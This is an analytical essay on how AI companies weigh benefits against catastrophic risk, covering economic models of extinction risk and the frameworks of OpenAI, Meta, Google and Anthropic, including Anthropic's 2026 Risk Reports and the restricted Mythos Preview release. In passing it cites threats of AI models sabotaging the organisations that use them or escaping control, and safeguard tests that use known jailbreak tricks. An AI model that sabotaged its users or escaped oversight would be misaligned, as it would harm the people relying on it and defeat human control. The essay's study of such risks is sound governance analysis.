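The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when people know very little about extreme outcomes. They can't rule out very bad outcomes, and as outcomes get worse, their probability may shrink more slowly than the harm grows, so the worst cases dominate the expected loss. In his model, people should pay an unlimited amount to avoid the danger unless the analyst limits how bad it could be, and the answer then depends heavily on that limit. Critics, including the economist William Nordhaus, replied that this result follows only from particular assumptions about the probabilities and how people value losses.

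In Jones's first model, the loss from extinction stays finite as long as γ is above 1 and later years count for less, because the welfare that people could lose then has an upper limit. But unlikely, pessimistic estimates still matter a great deal. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%. She should use the weighted average, about 2.1%, which is 21 times the figure she thinks most likely. With γ at 3 and no change in death rates, the highest acceptable risk is 1.9%, so the average is too high even though her most likely figure is far below the limit.

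Safety tests could narrow the range. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows the true risk at first, and more dangerous systems fail tests more often. The best plan is to launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. But he assumes the tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so much uncertainty would remain.

### An influenced estimate in an exact formula

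Someone who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction after working through these models may have made no psychological error, because that is the correct answer if γ is 1 and the annual risk is 1%. Critics can dispute the value of γ, how many years AI would add to people's lives, or whose lives count, but the size of the accepted risk alone doesn't give them reason to suspect spillover.

However, the formula can't correct a bad estimate of the risk. If reading about cures and growth has made a reviewer think extinction is less likely, the formula counts those benefits twice, because they raise W₁, as they should, but also lower δ.

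In the spending model, a 1% risk means the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $4.9 trillion. If a reviewer mistakenly enters 0.1% and leaves every other input the same, the recommended amount falls to zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety at the higher risk but only 30 cents' worth at the lower one. If the true risk is 1%, spending nothing leaves it there instead of lowering it to 0.67%, a difference of about 26 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

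In Bostrom's basic model, the same tenfold error wouldn't change the choice between launching now and never launching, because 0.1% and 1% are both far below 97%. That choice depends largely on the assumption of 1,400 years of life, so a reader's enthusiasm could distort it more by making such a long life seem certain.

The inputs may not be independent either. Jones thinks extinction is most likely in the scenarios where AI raises living standards most. A reviewer who enters a higher growth rate because a new model is more capable should therefore consider entering a higher risk as well, although the affect heuristic would lead her to enter a lower one.

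A company can calculate the highest acceptable risk without estimating the actual risk, so it could get some protection by giving the two tasks to different teams. One team could work out from the benefits that the limit is 4.9%, while the other estimates the probability of extinction without seeing that limit or the benefits.

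## Rules on whether benefits can offset a catastrophic AI risk

In the economic models, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk short of certain extinction. Most AI companies give benefits a much smaller role in their written rules on catastrophic risk. A company can set a risk ceiling that no benefit can justify exceeding. It can use a balancing test, accepting more risk for more benefit, as the FDA does with drugs and Anthropic does under its policy. Or it can look at marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what other systems already make possible. In practice, companies mix these approaches.

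### Safeguards before release

OpenAI comes closest to setting a ceiling on risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model's ability reaches the level called High, for example because it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The next level, Critical, includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

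An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It must consider the model's abilities, the ways they could cause severe harm, the strength of the safeguards and the risk from other companies' models, but it is not required to consider benefits. The committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The framework doesn't list the permissible reasons for accepting it. The company's board can reverse the decision.

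The word "sufficiently" is also vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI generally hadn't said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI had to apply its rules for Critical models in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It cited Astra's results and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to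 Astra*, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra was Critical and needed stronger safeguards for release.

OpenAI's ceiling applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, not to dangerous abilities themselves, so even the most capable model can pass if the company judges its safeguards good enough.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a similar rule. Staff first rate how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. If releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with large-scale casualties, Meta may release it only once safeguards have cut the risk to "moderate or lower".

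Some of Meta's tests have numerical pass marks. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking puzzles in every category, with ten tries at each, Meta rates its risk of enabling major cyberattacks as moderate or lower. For biological weapons, Meta's example requires the model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in a test, or 40% when testers use known tricks to get around the safeguards. These figures are more precise than the word "sufficiently", but nobody can use them to work out how likely a catastrophe is.

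The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms to the public) acceptable, using criteria they define themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code, and also covers a Californian law. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards, and adds a safety margin. It must also write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion.

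OpenAI's criteria there don't include benefits either. But a company that chooses its own acceptable level of risk could set it higher because it expects large benefits. Those benefits would then have influenced the limit, even if nobody mentions them when deciding whether to release a particular model.

### Where benefits come in

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if a model could seriously help people do harm, Google must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level and protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. But the framework explicitly allows Google to do without the recommended protection for the weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

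Once Google publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and Google can't recall the copies. The balancing test therefore applies to the type of release that is hardest to reverse. Read literally, though, the test replaces only the security condition, so Google would still have to find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable.

Google's rules also consider benefits when deciding how strict precautions should be. For models that could greatly help cyberattackers, Google thinks very high security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because defenders can use AI too. For models that could fully automate the work of any of its teams improving AI, it recommends exceptional security even if that substantially harms innovation. This is how a balancing test should work, since a greater danger justifies giving up more. Google adds that safeguards should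 be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". When it calls a risk acceptable, it may therefore have already given some weight to benefits.

Meta has staff write down a model's anticipated benefits, likely abilities and intended uses at the start. They use this description to find comparable models, which help them anticipate risks and choose tests. Benefits don't come up again in the stage where Meta decides on release. However, a note beside the rule for models of moderate or lower risk lets Meta consider "additional factors" outside the framework in its final decisions. These could include benefits, or other harms that would make Meta stricter.

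Some benefits belong in the risk assessment because they change the chance of harm. When a model is very good at finding software flaws, Meta has to study how much this helps defenders and attackers in practice, and consider giving defenders special access.

### The risk that a release adds

How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a novice make a biological weapon than the tools available in 2021 would. Google compares the expected harm from misuse with a world without generative AI, and Meta considers disasters that people could not cause with existing tools alone, without general-purpose AI. These baselines stay roughly fixed as AI improves, so a company can't call its model harmless just because several others are equally dangerous.

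Google and OpenAI also use a changing baseline. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider which other models are publicly available. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. There is a good argument for this. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects few people while denying many its benefits.

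Google does not list other companies' models among the considerations for deploying models that greatly speed up AI research. The omission makes sense for the risk of losing control of a model, because a rival's uncontrollable model doesn't make Google's easier to control.

OpenAI puts more conditions on this argument. It can relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. But it must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two companies following this rule could not keep undercutting each other, but a third company with very weak safeguards could still lead both to weaken theirs to just above its own level.

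Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose a rule lets each release add at most one in 100,000 to the annual chance of a catastrophe, and companies make 20 releases that each add the maximum. If the risks add up, the annual chance rises by one in 5,000, even though every company followed the rule. Someone has to track the total, but no single company has much reason to do it.

### One model, three verdicts

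The three approaches can give different answers about the same model. The general release in the earlier example has a benefit of 100 units. If it has a one in 20,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 units, the expected loss is 50 units. Suppose the ceiling on risk is one in 100,000, and a release may add at most that much risk under the marginal-risk rule. No company has published these figures as its limits.

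Now suppose a rival already sells a similar model, and nine in ten people who would misuse the new model would otherwise misuse the rival's. The release then adds only a one in 200,000 chance of catastrophe, or an expected loss of 5. But most customers could also use the rival's model, so suppose the release adds only 4 units of benefit.

| Release | Ceiling | Balancing test | Marginal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
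| General, no similar model available | No: 1 in 20,000 is too high | Yes: 100 is more than 50 | No: adds 1 in 20,000 |
| General, rival sells a similar model | No: still 1 in 20,000 | No: 4 is less than 5 | Yes: adds 1 in 200,000 |
| Restricted, no similar model available | Yes: 1 in 200,000 | Yes: 60 is more than 5 | Yes: adds 1 in 200,000 |

In the second row, a company would get the balancing test wrong if it subtracted the risk that the rival already poses but still counted all 100 units of benefit. It would find a net gain of 95 instead of a net loss of 1. A rival reduces both the risk and the benefit that a release adds, so a company that mentions the rival only when discussing risk makes its own release look better than it is.

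All three approaches permit the restricted release, which keeps 60 units of benefit and a tenth of the risk. It also has a higher net gain than the general release when no similar model is available (55 against 50). A company that asks only whether benefits exceed risks could approve the general release without looking for a better option, but a ceiling on risk would force it to look for one.

### Should benefits count at all?

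A risk ceiling used alone allows any release below it, however small the benefit, so a company could expose the public to a one in 200,000 chance of catastrophe for a slightly better image filter. It also blocks a model just above the ceiling, even if the model might save many lives. A company could fix the first problem by also requiring the benefits to justify any risk below the ceiling, but the ceiling would still block some releases that a balancing test would approve.

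Benefits still influence decisions when the rules leave them out. A chief executive deciding whether to release or delay a model knows what it could earn and whom it could help. If the company has nowhere to record these benefits, outsiders can't check whether they were realistic or whether a restricted release would have kept most of them. A written balancing test at least gives outsiders the company's reasoning to criticise.

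The argument against balancing benefits against risks is strongest when the harm would fall on people who, unlike the natalizumab patients, had no say. An AI company that decides whether a release's benefits are worth the risk also has a large stake in saying yes, because it earns revenue from the release.

Balancing also sets no upper limit on the risk that benefits can justify. Under some of Bostrom's assumptions, people should accept a 97% risk of extinction if the only alternative is never building superintelligence. Someone who distrusts such conclusions could use a ceiling on risk to guard against persuasive arguments that rest on a bad assumption. The evidence is also lopsided, because a company can demonstrate many of a model's benefits before release but can only estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

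Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider limits on risk harder to apply reliably than limits on ability, but more principled, because risk is what people ultimately care about. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose which abilities should trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on those abilities when making decisions. The published frameworks mostly don't specify how much risk is acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and companies generally failed to give a number for the risk they would tolerate.

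Without that number, it is hard to tell whether a rule is a ceiling. Two reviewers could both find that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk even if one puts the remaining risk at one in a million and the other at one in 1,000. The second may have accepted more risk because the model is so useful, without saying so.

### How benefits can still get a model past a ceiling

A ceiling stops people from using benefits to excuse a risk, but benefits can still influence their judgment of how large the risk is. In the first row of the table, the true probability is five times the ceiling. If reading about cures led a reviewer to estimate that probability at one in 100,000, the model would pass. The rating experiments can't show whether reading about benefits ever shifts estimates that much.

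Under a balancing test, benefits would count twice, as they can in the economic models, because they would lower the risk estimate and then be weighed against it. Under a ceiling, they would only lower the estimate, but this would be harder to notice because the official reasons for the release would be only about risk.

To estimate marginal risk, a reviewer must judge both the danger of the new model and the danger that exists without it, and can get either wrong. When similar models are compared, some errors affect both and cancel out, as in Gryphon's comparison of altered and natural viruses. But an error about how many attackers already have an alternative can change the estimate greatly. In the second row, the new model adds a risk of one in 200,000 because 90% of its potential misusers would otherwise use the rival's. If an enthusiastic reviewer put that share at 99%, the added risk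 would fall to one in two million.

The order in which companies record benefits and risks may also affect their safety decisions. Meta's staff write down the anticipated benefits before they assess the danger, although they could probably find comparable models using only a list of abilities and intended uses. Meta's chief AI officer both helps to assign the initial risk rating and approves the release. OpenAI introduces each dangerous ability together with its benefits. For example, it describes biological skills as "unlocking discoveries and cures" as well as making weapons easier to build. It is not known whether any of these practices changes a rating, but a company could easily avoid them.

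A company can also decide in advance what to do when it is unsure. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, as it did with Astra in August. Under this practice, a reviewer who doubts that a model is dangerous must still show that it isn't before clearing it. She may still feel pressure to clear it. OpenAI reported that its stricter security had caused great cost and delays to research, and that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covered.

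Fixed test scores leave less room for a reviewer's feelings about a model to affect a safety decision. A reviewer who loves a new model can't easily turn a score of 80% on Meta's hacking puzzles into 70%, and a model that reaches 75% is provisionally treated as high-risk until it has gone through harder tests. Meta also keeps some of its safety tests from the teams that train the model, so that they can't train it specifically to do well on them. But people still have to decide what a score means for the world. If they set the threshold before anyone knows what a particular model is good for, its benefits can't influence the threshold unless the company revises it after seeing the results.

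A safety margin gives some protection against whatever influence remains. If a company suspected that its reviewers' estimates could be up to five times too low, it could require an estimate of at most one in 500,000 to meet a ceiling of one in 100,000. In the example, this would block even the restricted release, which has an estimated risk of one in 200,000 and a net gain of 55 units. The company would have to improve its safeguards or find better evidence that its reviewers' estimates were not too low.

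## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised enough safeguards to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its work justify the risks.

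Anthropic explained in the policy that the danger to the public depends on everyone who builds powerful AI. If one careful company stopped to work on safeguards, careless ones might take the lead, and the careful company would also lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It still publishes the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, without committing to adopt them alone.

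In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A balancing test is also easier to satisfy than a fixed limit, because a company can justify a higher risk by listing more benefits.

Anthropic still has firmer rules for two situations, both involving models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must match their precautions or wait. Benefits don't affect the decision under either rule. But each rule applies only if Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, which it may never have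 in a close race.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve each Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board, must also approve the report. But executives need to argue from marginal risk only if they have judged the industry-wide risk to be high. If enthusiasm for a model lowered their estimate of that risk, they would see no need for the argument, and the report would not need approval from the board or the Trust.

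Anthropic (2026) lists the later revisions on its policy page. In April, it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, and it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The July version still begins with Anthropic's aim of ensuring that its models' benefits exceed their costs.

### The February report

The first Risk Report covers four threats in 74 pages. For each one, staff describe how the harm might come about, what the company's models can do and which safeguards exist, and then give a rating in words. Most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

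| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI models sabotage the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research so fast that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control | Very low |
| People with few resources make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-equipped groups make new kinds, far deadlier than Covid-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

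The benefits take up about four pages. Anthropic says that staying among the leading developers lets it do three things. It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, and its examples include research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days and a 70% to 75% discount for nonprofits. It can also develop safety methods cheap enough for other companies to copy. Finally, it can tell governments and the public what advanced models can do, more credibly than it could as an outsider.

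In a single paragraph, Anthropic judged that the risks were low and that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things.

### Risks of a model, benefits of a company

The risks in the February report mostly concern particular models. Staff asked what someone could do with Opus 4.6, or what it might do by itself. But hardly any of the benefits depend on Opus 4.6, because they come from the company as a whole. Anthropic could have released the model three months later and still offered the discount, published its safety research and advised governments.

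The risks and benefits also share no scale, so a "very low" risk can't be subtracted from a discount for nonprofits. Anthropic does describe a common measure in an appendix, expected damage, which is the probability of each harm times its size, added up over all the harms. Its staff sometimes make rough estimates of expected damage when they choose which threats to study, but the verdict on risks and benefits doesn't include one.

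One risk does come from the company as a whole. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help other developers build them sooner, for instance by attracting investment to the industry or showing rivals what is possible, and those developers may take fewer precautions. This risk is the natural counterpart to the benefits of staying at the frontier, since both come from the same choice. Anthropic discusses it for about a page and does not rate it. The company thinks faster progress could raise the risk by leaving less time for safety research and regulation, or lower it by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It calls this risk a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk.

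Much of the benefit inventory is about risk. A reader who cared only about preventing catastrophes would want to know whether Anthropic's safety methods spread to other companies and whether its advice led to better laws. By the test suggested at the start, those entries also belong in the risk inventory. Anthropic could try to estimate, on the same scale as the threats, how much its presence raises the chance of a catastrophe and how much its research lowers it. Any such estimate would be very rough, but it would show which effect the company thinks is larger.

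Judging the company as a whole can also hide a release that should be delayed. Suppose its work brings 100 units of benefit a year, in the units used earlier, from five releases. Four of the releases carry an expected loss of 4 units each and the fifth carries 30. The total expected loss is 46, so the company passes the test comfortably. But if delaying the fifth release until it was safe would reduce the benefit by only 10 units, the company should delay it. A verdict on "continued AI development and deployment" can't reveal this, because it compares only continuing with stopping. Anthropic writes, correctly, that it would lose a hard-won opportunity if it stopped being a frontier company, but a three-month delay would not have that effect.

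Anthropic says twice that the benefits section may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. This is right under a balancing test, but it means the company would estimate the benefits in detail only once it needed them to be large. It could guard against this by estimating them now, while little depends on the answer, and explaining any later increase.

### Sixteen employees

The rating for automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed that part of the report in May and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed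 up substantially before AI automates all of it.

Anthropic knew this judgment was shaky. On 10 February it had written that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". We would most expect a general feeling about a model to influence subjective assessments.

But enthusiasm for a model could raise its risk rating instead of lowering it. An employee who loves working with a model will probably think it very capable, and for this threat a more capable model is more dangerous. The affect heuristic predicts a lower rating only if liking the model makes people feel that it is safe. With 16 people answering questions about speed and ability, we can't tell which effect was stronger.

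### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, 186 pages long, on 14 August. It raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This category covers much the same ground as sabotage did in February. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, the company also revised its earlier verdict on known chemical and biological weapons for the worse after finding a problem with its safeguards. The post says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the February table gives "very low", so that rating seems to have risen as well.

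Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the benefits are in section 5.3 this time. Webull reported that Anthropic still judged that its models passed the "societal cost-benefit test", with the benefits of current deployment outweighing the risks, but acknowledged that the balance could shift as the models became more capable. In February, Anthropic had appealed to the position that deployment gives the company. If the argument did change, it moved closer to comparing the benefits and risks of the same action, because deploying a model also exposes the public to much of its risk.

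The ratings worsened, but the verdict stayed the same. That can be reasonable if the benefits were much larger than the risks to begin with, but readers can't check this because the February report doesn't give the highest risk that its benefits could justify. In the economic models, that figure follows directly from the benefits. If Anthropic had stated in February how far each rating would have to rise before the company changed course, readers could have seen in August how close each rating was to that point.

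Outside checks on the August report were limited. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not used its new power to request a review, though METR did review two parts of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept private.

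### Did the benefits make the risks look smaller?

Anthropic's risk ratings rose in 2026, even though its models became much more useful during the year. Anthropic said it raised the misalignment rating because of new evidence about the danger. This suggests that good news about AI does not simply make its dangers look smaller.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company had decided not to make available to the general public. Staff thought it was far more capable than any earlier model and the best aligned they had released, meaning that it best followed their intentions. They still rated its risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

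Those two findings are compatible because Anthropic's staff split the risk into two parts. A model does harm by itself only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so they assessed attempts and success separately. Suppose a new model is half as likely as its predecessor to attempt something harmful on any given task. If staff give it five times as many unsupervised tasks, and its attempts are twice as likely to succeed, the total risk is five times as high (0.5 × 5 × 2). Someone judging from a general impression of a well-behaved model would easily miss this increase. Splitting the question, as Kahneman and colleagues recommend for business decisions, seems to have helped.

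In the same document, Anthropic thought the risk had gone up but described both the old and the new level as "very low", so the label alone doesn't show the increase. Anthropic also reported errors in its training and safety processes. It didn't think they mattered much for this model, but said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable ones.

A weaker form of spillover is still possible. The ratings might have risen further if the people who set them had not known about the benefits. To test this, Anthropic would need a second set of ratings from people who had seen only the evidence about harm, and it has not published any such ratings.

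### An estimate just under two

The best candidate for spillover involves the speed of AI research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and if automated research is a plausible cause.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer normally trains with three times as much computing power each year, and its methods become three times as efficient. Its models then improve as if it had nine times the computing power. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, as if it had 81 times the computing power (9 × 9).

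This requires more than doubling the pace of research. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which would normally take them three years. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Because researchers also need computing power for experiments and good ideas become harder to find, she concludes that AI might have to make researchers about ten times as fast to keep overall progress at double the old rate. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic employees have informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

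In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff were less certain in the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 at a speed-up of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

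In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Spillover could explain the public wording, but it doesn't fit well, for several reasons. The case for it is that fast research greatly benefits the people doing it, so an employee delighted by the pace might be slow to see it as a warning. Anthropic's description of the threat also mentions "enormous benefits" before the dangers.

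Spillover would have lowered the company's own estimate, but the main report, which is private, gives a speed-up of just under twofold, and possibly more. METR later arrived at nearly the same figure. Anthropic's public description differed from its estimate, so the cause probably lies in how the public version was written. The public wording also kept the company below a threshold that brings extra duties, though nobody has shown that this was the motive.

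New data account for part of the difference between August and November. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If outsiders whose job is to look for danger were surprised too, the lower summer estimate doesn't need a special explanation. Brinsa writes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down, so he was hardly playing the matter down.

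The quantity is also very hard to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

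### Crossing the threshold

In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

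The policy applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling. The August statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", covered only what had already happened. A company that wants an early warning should care more about what it expects, because by the time it can measure a doubling, the faster progress is already under way.

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop, but the April version of the policy requires it to carry out ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its AI development and test its models' behaviour systematically. If a Risk Report covers models past the threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly. The two rules about competitors also take effect at the threshold.

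The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. It will be the first since Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and it may be the first in which the benefits section matters much to the decision. The outside review, like the board's vote on marginal risk, depends on the company's own estimate of how far AI development has progressed. If that estimate is slightly too low, the company can end up skipping review by the people most likely to notice the error.

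### One skill on both lists

In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of a single skill. The model was very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, those organisations could look for and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

Anthropic was choosing between release options, and a limited release suits a skill like finding software flaws unusually well. A fairly small number of organisations maintain much of the software everyone depends on, so a company can keep a large part of the security benefit while giving access to few people. Restricting access to a drug design model would lose more of the benefit, because useful discoveries might come from thousands of laboratories. A general release would also have given attackers and defenders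 the model on the same day, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

The restriction reduced other risks as well. Because the public had no access, Anthropic's April assessment could leave out ways the model might cause harm by itself through outside use. That assessment did not cover deliberate misuse, and cyberattacks are not among the four threats in the February Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that they weren't a core threat in August either. Anthropic's clearest decision of the year about benefits and risks therefore concerned cyberattacks, which are not central to its formal verdicts on benefits and risks.

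The decision is some evidence against spillover, since an exciting benefit did not lead Anthropic to treat the danger as small. The reason may be that nobody could read about one without the other. A test result showing that a model finds flaws quickly is evidence of both the benefit and the danger. A reviewer reading about faster drug design isn't reminded of hackers in the same way. If this explanation is right, spillover should be weaker when the benefit and the danger come from the same ability than when unrelated benefits are listed beside the risk. None of the experiments described earlier tested this.

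Ordinary users got most of the non-security benefits of a Mythos-class model about two months after the selected organisations did. On 2 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Within days it put Claude Fable 5 on general release, with its security skills largely held back. In the terms used earlier, the company gave up a small part of B in return for a lower p.

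### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The promised benefit of Glasswing was safer software, which depends on someone repairing the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

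A benefit inventory could accurately list "found more than 5,000 flaws", but a reader who took this to mean 5,000 repairs would overestimate the benefit more than twentyfold. Most people who saw ordinary drug advertisements similarly overestimated the benefit of statins, and a table of outcomes corrected the mistake for many of them. Including the number of repairs in the inventory would do the same for its readers.

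If the 217 repairs took the seven months from April to November, the remaining 4,866 would take 13 years at the same rate of about 31 a month. The pace could well increase, since AI models can help write repairs as well as find flaws. But someone still has to check that each report is real and that the repair doesn't break anything else, and many maintainers have little time. Jones expects similar bottlenecks across the economy.

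The count of 217 repairs probably understates what the programme has achieved. Organisations that found flaws in their own software may have fixed them without recording them in a public ledger, and a ledger can lag behind the repairs. The flaws also differ greatly in importance, so the 217 could include many of the worst. On the other hand, some of the flaws might have been found without Mythos, and for those Glasswing deserves credit only for finding them sooner.

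Limiting access to the model also kept a powerful tool from most attackers for as long as they had nothing similar, a benefit that doesn't depend on repairs. Unlike the repairs, which last, this protection ends when comparable models become widely available. Forecasting Glasswing's benefit therefore requires estimates of how many repairs maintainers can finish each month and how many months they have before then, neither of which is included in a count of discoveries.
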